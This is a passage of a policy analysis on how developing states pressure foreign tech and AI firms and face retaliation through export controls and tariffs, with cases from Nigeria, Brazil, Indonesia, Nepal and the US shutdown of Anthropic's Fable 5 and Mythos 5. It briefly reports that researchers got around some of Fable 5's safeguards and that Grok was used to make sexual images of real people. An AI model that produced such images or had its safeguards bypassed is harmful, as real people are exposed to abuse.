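Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that Nigerian law already required most of what Meta promised. He saw no strong evidence that Meta had changed how it treats Nigerians' data. The privacy notices and consent options that Nigerians see are part of a worldwide system that Meta built under pressure from stricter places such as Europe. Compared with what would have happened without them, the orders achieved almost nothing.

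The commission defends the settlement, saying it prefers correcting breaches to relying on fines. allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026) describes one tangible result, a two-year programme of training, research and public awareness campaigns supported by Meta. The programme could help a young regulator, but it also makes the regulator partly dependent on the goodwill of a company it supervises.

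It is hard to tell how much Meta's threat to leave contributed. Meta had also argued that the commission denied it a fair hearing, and the two sides announced their talks on the day the court was due to rule. The commission may have been more worried about losing the case than about Facebook leaving.

The commission had promised not to pursue the old dispute, but that promise didn't bind private citizens, who have partly reopened the question. In September 2026 a Lagos court held that Meta had violated six applicants' privacy by profiling them for advertising without a lawful basis, according to *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026). The judge told Meta to stop processing their data unlawfully and to file proof by 20 November that its Nigerian operations comply with the law.

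The court awarded a thousandth of the general damages that the applicants had asked for. If the applicants split the award equally, each will get nearly $17,000, and 20,000 awards of that size would exceed all three regulators' penalties combined. Further awards are not assured, because Meta can appeal, and another Nigerian court dismissed a $25 million privacy suit the same month because the applicant hadn't provided enough evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*).

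The FCCPC has held its position for longer. In April 2025 it announced that the tribunal had sided with it on nearly all the contested issues (FCCPC, 2025). By September 2026 Meta was seeking an out-of-court settlement, according to *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (Africa Intelligence, 2026). The size of that settlement will show whether the agency's persistence worked. The earlier threats haven't deterred Nigeria either. *Nigeria Media Probe Targets Google, Meta, X Over Pay* (Ncube, 2026) reports that the FCCPC was to investigate Meta, Alphabet and X over their use of media content after a presidential directive in July 2026.

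### Keeping a local service connected in South Africa

In South Africa, Facebook (now Meta) said it would remove GovChat, a local service that citizens use to contact the government, from WhatsApp's business interface. GovChat complained to the Competition Commission in November 2020 and asked the Competition Tribunal for urgent help. Four months later the tribunal barred Facebook from removing GovChat while the investigation continued.

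The final decision has taken far longer. The commission referred the case for prosecution in 2022, and the tribunal will hear it in May 2027 (Mawson, 2026, *Araxi will take Meta on to the bitter end*), six and a half years after the complaint. Araxi, the listed company behind GovChat, still wants damages because it believes Meta's conduct cost it a lot of money.

A business that builds on a foreign AI model through an API is in much the same position as GovChat. The tribunal's order required only a competition authority that could act before the business failed, not a new AI law or a judgment about the technology. Such an order would help less if the supplier had no assets in the country or if its own government had ordered the cut-off.

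### A sales ban in Indonesia and two blocks on Grok

Indonesia used its control over smartphone sales to win investment. Its rules require smartphones to have about 40% local content, which a company can meet through manufacturing, software or investment in innovation. In October 2024 the industry ministry refused to let Apple sell the iPhone 16 because Apple had fallen short of its commitments. According to press reports, Apple raised its offer from about $10 million to $100 million and then $1 billion. The two sides signed an agreement in February 2025, and the phone went on sale that April.

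The deal included a supplier's factory for AirTags, which are small tracking devices, and training for software developers, but no iPhone factory. Indonesia won a share of the benefits on paper, but promised investment can arrive late or never. But in July 2025, as part of a trade framework with the United States, Indonesia agreed to exempt American companies from the local-content requirements it had used to get the deal.

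In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. This is the only one of the eight cases in which a government cut off an AI developer's own model. Within days X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people on the platform to put them in revealing clothes for any user, and that it would block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia at the start of February, both after assurances from the company.

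Malaysia has only about 34 million people, and xAI had far more to lose in Britain, the European Union and California, which were investigating the same images at the same time. The blocks may have hurried the company along, but they can't be credited with a change that these larger markets were also demanding. The change also didn't fully work, since journalists could still get Grok to produce similar images afterwards.

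### Nepal's ban on 26 platforms

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, because they had not registered with the communications ministry. Registering was inexpensive. TikTok and the messaging service Viber had registered and stayed online. Most of the others had ignored the deadline, perhaps because they expected registering to lead to orders to remove content, or because Nepal was too small a market.

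The ban lasted less than a week. Young Nepalis, already angry about corruption, saw it as an attempt to silence them, and at least 19 people died when police fired on protesters on 8 September. The government lifted the ban that night without winning any concessions from the platforms, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

Brazil had blocked one network, leaving its citizens many others, whereas Nepal blocked nearly all of them at once, including those that families used to talk to relatives working abroad. The comply, evade or leave model includes only the company's losses, but a government that blocks a service also imposes losses on its own people. It must be able to withstand their anger for longer than the company can do without their business.

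### Which demands succeeded

| Case | Main demand | Main tool | Company's response | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Meta, 2024 | Stop training AI on users' posts | Order | Agreed a plan after two months | Notices, easier opt-out and no minors' data, in Brazil | Legality of the training left open |
| Brazil and X, 2024 | Block accounts, name a representative | Block | Resisted, then complied | Both demands met, in Brazil | Accounts could return |
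| Brazil and TikTok, 2026 | Protect children's data | Fine | Agreed a compliance plan | Data deletion and limits on minors due, in Brazil | Too early to know |
| Nigeria's data commission and Meta, 2025 | Consent for targeted advertising, approval for data transfers | Orders and fine | Sued, threatened to leave, settled | Little visible change | Commission dropped the orders after eight months |
| South Africa and Meta, 2021 | Keep GovChat on WhatsApp | Interim order | Contested the case | Legal bar on removing GovChat | Full hearing in May 2027 |
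| Indonesia and Apple, 2024–25 | Local content | Sales ban | Promised investment | Training and a supplier's factory promised, in Indonesia | Trade framework exempted American companies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and xAI, 2026 | Stop sexual images of real people | Block | Restricted image editing | Partly worldwide | Restrictions leaked |
| Nepal and 26 platforms, 2025 | Register with the government | Block | Most ignored it | Nothing | Ban ended within a week |

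Companies responded faster to blocks than to fines. X gave in after 39 days and xAI within weeks, while Meta was still negotiating over Nigeria's $220 million fine more than two years after the FCCPC imposed it. A company keeps its customers while it appeals a fine, so delay costs it little, but a block loses it money every day the dispute lasts. Interim orders such as South Africa's have a similar advantage without cutting off the service, so they are more attractive to a country whose people depend on it.

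The burden of complying mattered at least as much. Meta could send Brazilians a notice it had already written for Europeans, and X could block nine accounts in an afternoon, but Nigeria wanted Meta to change how it makes money. Apple agreed to spend much more than the other companies, but only once, and it did not have to change its product. In these cases, no developing country acting alone made a company redesign a product worldwide. The closest case was Grok, where several large markets applied pressure at once.

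Low cost wasn't enough for Nepal, however, and market size explains only part of the pattern. Brazil's economy is roughly eight times the size of Nigeria's, which helps explain why Meta threatened to leave Nigeria but not Brazil. But two Nigerian agencies got different results from Meta in the same market. The Data Protection Commission settled before the court ruled and lost its fine, while the FCCPC won its first appeal and got Meta to seek a settlement. An agency that can sustain a long lawsuit gets more from companies, whatever the size of its market.

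Meta twice threatened to leave Nigeria and carried out neither threat. This gives other governments only a weak reason to be sceptical of such threats, because the orders that Meta found most burdensome never took full effect. A regulator can test a threat more safely by starting with one demand, as Brazil did, than by issuing a dozen at once.

### Why these cases are a poor guide to frontier AI

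Famous cases are not a fair sample. Governments tend to pursue public disputes that they expect to win, and nobody reports the demands that ministers drop after private lobbying. Suppose governments consider 100 demands, pursue the 20 most promising and win 12. The visible success rate is 60%, but if they would have won only eight of the other 80, the true rate for all 100 is 20%. Quiet successes also go unrecorded, such as when a company adds a label at a regulator's request, which could partly offset this error. The bias towards larger countries is harder to correct. Barbados, for example, has no case here, most likely because starting one has never been worthwhile.

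Most of the cases also involve platforms that sell advertising and depend on an audience in the country. A developer that sells only AI subscriptions has less to lose in countries where few people pay for them, and it may have no local assets that a court could freeze, as one did with Starlink's bank accounts.

Training is even harder to police. Anyone with a Brazilian Facebook account could check whether Meta had sent the notice, but people outside Meta can't easily check whether a teenager's photographs went into a model. Deleting the originals afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The ANPD was able to step in within a week because Meta had announced the start date of its new policy. Developers that collect Brazilians' posts and pictures from the open web don't have to announce anything to the people who made them.

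## What stronger states and companies can do in return

AI developers and their home states can retaliate against regulation, so a rule can offset the technology gap only if the deployer state can keep it despite that retaliation. Counter-pressure is anything they do, or threaten to do, that would leave a deployer state worse off for adopting or keeping a rule. One form is withholding technology. In July 2024, after Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on users' posts, Meta suspended its generative AI features in the country. It did not launch its AI assistant there until October, after the dispute had ended. The other is punishing regulation through trade, usually with tariffs on goods unrelated to technology.

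When a company withholds a model, the people who use it lose out, and they may blame either side. A tariff instead hurts exporters, such as sugar growers or aircraft makers, who had no part in the dispute and so have a reason to lobby their own government against the rule. A company can refuse to supply a product on its own, but only a government can impose tariffs or forbid a company to serve foreigners.

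### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general sale and offered it to about fifty organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. Twelve were named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also had access, and Anthropic offered the EU access after talks.

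Anthropic soon wanted to expand the programme to 120 organisations. The White House blocked the plan, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, according to ORF Middle East, a branch of an Indian think tank. At that point, a deployer state needed the consent of both the company and the US government.

Governments without access had to prepare for attacks made with tools they couldn't examine. On 23 April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called an emergency meeting with the central bank, the national payments operator and the computer emergency response team, and told banks to share information about threats in real time. On 5 May a Singaporean minister told parliament that his government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. He said that Singapore could not test the model itself and relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and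 its contacts with AI companies, and that his government doesn't count on seeing each new leading model early (digital ministry, MDDI 2026).

Singapore is rich, technically skilled and on good terms with American developers, so a poorer country had little chance of doing better. Access did widen in early June, when Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Rieger's (2026) *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* reports that Canada's government also gained access that month.

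### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

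A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a bulletin from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It warns that companies might have to block foreign staff from both the chatbot and internal software that sends requests to the model automatically.

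The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the shutdown was disproportionate, and later found in tests that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would exploit the method, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this explanation rests on anonymous sources.

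US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, when the US government approved its return to a set of them on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies in this group. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners with the US government.

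In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity. It also promised to give the US government early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. The settlement included no similar promise to any deployer state, although the shutdown had affected users everywhere.

Most of those users probably lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and users could go back to Anthropic's older models. The same order against a model that a country's hospitals had used for a year would do much more damage.

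The directive showed that the US government could use its existing export powers to cut off worldwide access to a commercial model within hours. It was not a response to any foreign law, but a future administration could use the same powers in a dispute over a tax or a safety rule.

### Leicht's argument that access will become scarce

Before the June order, Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that the best models would soon be available only to a favoured few.

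Security is the first reason to restrict access. If a model could help someone attack a power grid or design a biological weapon, its developer has good reason to give access to defenders first, and then only to customers it has vetted. Developers also fear that competitors will copy their models through distillation. They can't recover their research costs if copies appear within six months, so Leicht expects stricter identity checks and more limited access for unknown customers.

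Leicht also expects a shortage of compute. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, so it welcomes customers anywhere, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could serve another customer. Older capabilities get cheaper each year, but he argues that the newest ones have become more expensive, and that a country competing with others needs the newest. When developers don't have enough chips for all their customers, a deployer state can no longer count on being an attractive market. In the comply, evade or leave model, scarcity shrinks M and makes the developer more willing to leave.

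Leicht thinks that once American officials oversee who gets a model for security reasons, they will eventually use that control for other purposes, because the Trump administration tends to link unrelated issues in negotiations. He pictures a queue for each new model, with American security agencies first, then trusted defenders, then vetted companies. Everyone else would get a restricted product some months later.

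Events in the spring and summer of 2026 fit parts of this. The White House cited security and scarce computing power as reasons for blocking the expansion of Glasswing. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let government agencies test new models for 30 days before release, which would give those agencies access before the public. Fable's return also involved rationing, since subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week.

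But the controls lasted only 18 days. The Next Web reports that several news outlets attributed the reversal to criticism from industry and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, though the government did not give these reasons. If the outlets are right, withholding a popular product harms the home state enough to limit how long it can do so, because American developers lose revenue and their customers have time to try alternatives.

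Later releases also contradicted Leicht's prediction for most users. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, at $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later, on 9 November, also for all users. It was a better model and cost 20% less, at $8 and $40. These are one company's list prices, and a harder task may use more tokens, but a worsening shortage wouldn't normally lead to a price cut.

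Mythos fits his account much better. According to tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, only a set of American organisations could use version 5.1 when it came out in September, while Anthropic again discussed foreign access with the US government. In November Anthropic invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the newest version through expanded verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). So far, access has become selective for the most dangerous capabilities and stayed open for nearly everything else. A developing country's programmers can therefore use the same model as programmers in California, but its cyber defence agency has to ask permission for the tools that American banks already have.

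### Chinese models as a way round

A government that fears an American cut-off can turn to Chinese open-weight models. On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash under a permissive licence, at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The US government's testing centre judged that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. According to ORF Middle East, Chinese models accounted for over 45% of weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models, up from under 2% in October 2024. This figure leaves out people who open ChatGPT directly, so it is a poor guide to what the general public uses, but it shows that programmers who can easily switch often choose Chinese models.

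Singapore takes a similar view of how much frontier models matter. When a member of parliament asked in July how the country would secure access to them after the American order, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied that they help with specific tasks, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, which make up a small proportion of demand. It said that capable models were already available for most other uses, and that Singapore would keep relationships with several providers and make the most of what it could still get.

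An eight-month lag is harder to accept in computer security, where the attacker may have the newest model. But Anthropic's tests in June suggest that the difference between models can be small for simple flaws, because much weaker models found the same ones.

Using Chinese models also exposes a country to decisions made in Beijing. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. ORF Middle East reads the order as a signal that moving abroad doesn't put a Chinese-developed model beyond Beijing's reach. It also expects American trade and security agencies to pressure countries that adopt Chinese models widely, as they did over Huawei's telecoms equipment. A country could therefore face pressure over its choice of supplier even if it didn't regulate any AI companies.

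### Digital clauses in trade agreements

The United States has openly used tariffs to change other countries' digital rules. On 26 October 2025 it signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia, in which each country promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". A digital services tax applies to the revenue that large technology companies earn from a country's users, and a government could design one to cover AI subscriptions.

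The words "in fact" matter because a tax can single out foreign companies without naming a country. A tax on every technology company with worldwide revenue above $1 billion, for example, would fall almost entirely on foreign companies in Cambodia, and mostly on American ones. A rule for developers of frontier models would likewise fall only on foreign companies in every deployer state, because these states have no frontier developers of their own. But the clause concerns taxes, so a safety rule wouldn't breach it.

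Malaysia went further than Cambodia. It agreed not to make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund, and to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would endanger "essential U.S. interests". These promises restrict whom Malaysia can work with as well as what it can charge.

In the July 2025 framework that exempted American companies from local-content rules, Indonesia also promised to abolish the tariff categories it had created for software and other digital goods, and to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States. Indonesia had set those tariffs at zero, so it lost no revenue, but it gave up the option of collecting some later.

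It is unclear how much legal force these promises have. After signing, the two sides still had to notify each other that they had completed their own legal procedures before the Malaysian and Cambodian agreements could take effect. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that all three countries had been bargaining to reduce. Washington has since looked for other legal grounds for tariffs. *US Section 301 Tariffs on Asia Explained, Up to 35%* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November it proposed tariffs on 14 economies, 12 of them in Asia, with comments due by 5 January 2027. A government considering dropping its digital promises has to take these proposed tariffs into account, even though the original ones are gone.

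### Who has backed down

In the clearest case, Canada was about to collect a 3% digital services tax from large companies, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. Given the timing, the repeal was almost certainly a response to Trump's decision.

In July 2025, as Pakistan was concluding a trade deal with the United States, it exempted foreign companies from a new 5% tax on digital sales that took effect that same month. India abolished its 6% levy on advertising bought from foreign online companies from April 2025, though it is less certain that American pressure was the cause. American trade officials had objected to India's digital levies for years, and new tariffs were days away, but India had also promised to drop these levies once countries agreed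 on a global tax deal. Abolishing the levy did little to protect India from tariffs. By the end of August 2025, the United States had put 50% tariffs on many Indian goods, half of that over India's purchases of Russian oil.

All three measures were taxes. Governments have given up a share of the benefits more readily than rules on how companies behave, perhaps because a tax has a known value that negotiators can weigh against a tariff. The nearest example of a government giving ground on a safety rule is the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI, and practical problems may have mattered as much there as American pressure. Governments don't always give up taxes either, as Britain kept its digital services tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in 2025.

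### The American case against Brazil

Brazil has held out longer than most countries and has faced retaliation for it. On 15 July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs when it judges that a foreign practice is "unreasonable" and burdens American commerce. The practice need not break any treaty, and the USTR both investigates and decides.

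The investigation covered digital trade and electronic payments, preferential tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, access for American ethanol, and illegal deforestation. On 1 June 2026, the USTR found Brazil's practices unreasonable. It then received more than 360 written comments and heard 77 witnesses before announcing a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods on 15 July. In the announcement, USTR head Jamieson Greer accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR, 2026), a description that fits the Brazilian court's dispute with X.

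Another target was Pix, a free instant-payment network run by Brazil's central bank. More than 160 million people had registered for it by early 2025, and it competes with American card companies (Stan, 2026, *Brazil’s Pix becomes a trade flashpoint with the US*). Brazil replied on 1 July 2026 that Pix had enlarged the market and doesn't discriminate against foreign companies (Emilio, 2026, *Brasil reage aos EUA*). Pix was targeted even though it is a public service and doesn't restrict anybody. A country that tried to catch up by offering a free national AI assistant could therefore face the same complaint if the assistant took customers from American developers.

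The tariff took effect on 22 July, with exemptions for many agricultural, aerospace, pharmaceutical, energy and industrial products, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026). A Reuters report on the earlier proposal, carried by the Financial Express, lists beef, coffee and rare earths among the goods the administration planned to exempt. Tariffs on these goods would have raised prices for American shoppers and manufacturers. A country therefore has some protection if it sells goods the home state can't easily buy elsewhere.

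On 25 November the United States moved to close some of the gaps by proposing a 10% tariff on finished Brazilian aircraft and higher duties on sugar imported above a quota. Greer said the measures would "help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). The proposal had an effect before anyone paid the tariff. Shares in Embraer, Brazil's aircraft maker, fell by about 6% in São Paulo, according to Vargas's *US Proposes 10% Tariff on Brazilian Jets* (2026).

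Brazil's government said the new proposal was meant to make it change its rules on Pix and digital commerce, and that it would not yield to such threats. It kept open the possibility of a complaint to the World Trade Organization and tariffs of its own, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026). It also complained that Washington never sent the terms for a possible trade agreement that it had promised in August. At the start of December, the 25% tariff was in force, while the measures on aircraft and sugar were still proposals. Comments on the sugar duty close on 30 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026), and a hearing will follow on 14 January 2027.

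There is little sign that the tariffs have softened Brazil's digital rules. Its data protection authority suspended live streams on Discord, an American service, within weeks of the July tariff. The Chamber of Deputies did postpone its vote on the AI bill in June, the month of the American finding, but the Chamber's president gave domestic reasons. The USTR set one 25% tariff for all six subjects, so no one can say how much of it is due to digital policy, and the United States could keep it because of ethanol or deforestation even if Brazil repealed every digital rule.

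### What makes a country vulnerable

The table shows how much seven countries depended on selling goods to the United States in 2024 and how they have responded to American pressure over digital policy. The export figures are rounded.

| Country | Goods exports to the US, relative to GDP | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 21% | Promised no discriminatory digital tax |
| Canada | 18% | Announced repeal of its digital tax |
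| Malaysia | 10% | Promised no discriminatory digital tax, and more |
| India | 2% | Abolished its levy on foreign advertising |
| Indonesia | 2% | Gave up digital tariffs and some local-content rules |
| Brazil | 2% | Refused to change its rules |
| Pakistan | 1.5% | Exempted foreign companies from its digital tax |

None of the three countries with high exposure resisted. India, Indonesia and Pakistan also made concessions, although their exposure was about as low as that of Brazil, which did resist. National averages may hide part of the explanation. Pakistan's textile mills sell more to the United States than to any other country, and a few well-organised exporters can strongly influence a trade ministry. Brazil's government may also have gained support at home by standing up to Washington.

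A small country can lose far more from retaliation than it collects from a levy. Karsia, the invented country with a 5% levy on foreign AI subscriptions, collects at most $5 million a year from it. Suppose Karsia also sells $2 billion of clothing and fruit a year to the developers' home state. If a tariff cut those sales by 10%, exporters would lose $200 million in revenue. Even if they made up most of that by selling elsewhere, and Karsians lost only $50 million in income, the levy would be worth keeping only if the chance of that tariff were below 10%. The home state can therefore get the levy repealed by threatening a tariff, even if it probably wouldn't impose one.

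Dependence on a single supplier is the other kind of exposure, and the number of countries where a customer's suppliers are based matters more than the number of suppliers. In June 2026 a customer with a second American model could keep working because the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An order covering every American frontier model would have disabled both of that customer's models. A ministry is safer if it can also run an open-weight model on chips in its own country, and safer still if it has tried moving its work to that model before an emergency.

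Good relations with the home state don't replace that preparation. Chatham House concludes that aligning with the United States or China to get better access wouldn't guarantee middle powers the best models in a crisis. Canada was one of the few governments with access to Mythos, but it had held that access for less than two weeks when the American order shut foreigners out of the newest version.

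A government can write its rules in ways that reduce the risk of retaliation. Karsia's levy is an easy target because it applies only to foreign subscriptions. An ordinary sales tax on all software, local or foreign, would raise similar revenue and be much harder to call discriminatory. Similarly, if Karsia asked developers for the incident reports that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires of them, American officials would have to explain why a duty that is acceptable in California is unfair abroad. The United States could still retaliate, since Section 301 lets the USTR decide for itself what is unreasonable, but American companies would be less likely to ask their government for help because they would already have prepared the reports.

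## Binding international rules: what exists and whom it can bind

A treaty could remove some of the grounds for retaliation. If the United States had agreed that Brazil may demand incident reports from AI developers, American trade officials would struggle to call the demand unreasonable. International rules could also reach further than national ones, because only a developer's home state, not a deployer state, can inspect its laboratories. No existing treaty imposes a testing or reporting duty on frontier developers, though several groups of governments say they want something close to such a duty.

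### What a binding rule needs

A rule between states needs consent, a clear duty, verification and a cost for breach.

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, normally by ratifying it. Signing alone doesn't oblige a state to carry the treaty out. In the United States, ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can stop it. The main exception to the need for consent is the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member.

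A duty is clear when two honest observers would agree on whether a state had broken it. A duty to pass on an incident report within three days meets this test, unlike a duty to "promote trustworthy AI". Verification means that someone outside the government can find out whether a state has complied. This is difficult for AI because satellites can detect a large data centre but not the model inside it, so inspectors would need access to company records, chips or the model itself. The consequence of a breach can be a trade penalty, the loss of a benefit, or the other members' refusal to meet their own obligations.

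Treaties also bind companies only through states. If Kenya ratified a treaty requiring tests before a frontier model is released, it would have to pass a law imposing those tests on frontier developers under its jurisdiction, but Kenya has no such developers. OpenAI's duties would change only if the United States ratified the treaty or if Kenya made the tests a condition of sale, and Kenya's small market would limit its leverage to enforce that condition.

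### The Council of Europe convention

The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Five of the eleven are developing countries, all in Latin America. No African government took part, and neither did China or India.

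States that ratify the convention must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to complain. For private companies, states can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". This choice makes the duty much less clear for companies, where developing countries need it most. The convention also exempts national security and most research done before a model is released.

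The convention relies mainly on governments to report on their own compliance and discuss the reports at a conference of members, with no inspectors or fines. The United States signed it under the Biden administration but has not ratified it. A developing country outside the original group can ask to join once the convention is in force, but all existing members must agree. Joining would give it a template and some legal help, but no power over foreign developers.

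### What the United Nations has set up

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, but neither can impose duties on anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The experts present their report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, scientists and campaigners exchange practices, according to UN Geneva (2025).

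The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Its joint secretariat consists of the UN's telecommunications agency, UNESCO and the office of the UN's technology envoy, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening. The Dialogue's most important achievement may have been attendance, since Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safety, argues in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that governments already have the roadmap and should now act.

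The Security Council has far more legal power. It held a session on AI on 23 September 2026, and that day Guterres warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as reported in Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The Council could order every state to license its developers, but the two home states, the United States and China, each have a veto, so it can bind them only when neither objects.

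Two months later, in a wider Council debate on technology and conflict, Guterres was still asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. He asked only for a "framework" for frontier models in general.

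### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it a year later. The proposal focused on joint innovation, help for countries with less technology, and coordination of rules and technical standards. These aims appeal to governments that care more about gaining access to AI than about restraining it. Like any international organisation, it binds only its members, and only to what they accept in its founding document and later agreements. A promise to cooperate on standards commits members to little, and China's proposal contained no plan for inspecting developers.

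The organisation is more likely to bring a developing country a share of the benefits than to constrain those who are ahead. Training places, cheap computing time or a model in a local language would count as an offset if ordinary Chinese trade and aid would not have provided them. They would also deepen dependence on one supplier. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats the summer's meetings as signs of a growing split. Such a split gives each side reason to offer undecided countries more, but also to resent their dealings with the other side.

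### Two calls from smaller groups of states

On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission ask companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

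The first leaders to sign the Call included William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, but no American or Chinese leader. By 20 November the number of states had grown to 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Call comes closer than any other current text to describing what a binding regime would need. But the word "explore" commits the signatories to very little, and testing that a company requires of itself is still legally voluntary.

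France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. This commitment could help a small regulator more than the commitment's modest legal status suggests, because the regulator can read public reports for free and without a treaty. Companies also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but they have nothing to comply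 with in countries that have no such standards.

### Bridgetown, November 2026

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, reports more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Military uses of AI were off the agenda.

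The meeting produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also asked for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, shared regional pools of chips, and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, linked the summit to the Norwegian-Finnish appeal.

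The organisers had not planned to negotiate an outcome, so the Call to Action is a statement of aims from a meeting and, unlike a treaty, has no parties. Barbados and the Secretary-General are its clearest supporters. An American diplomat attended, but that does not mean the United States consented to it.

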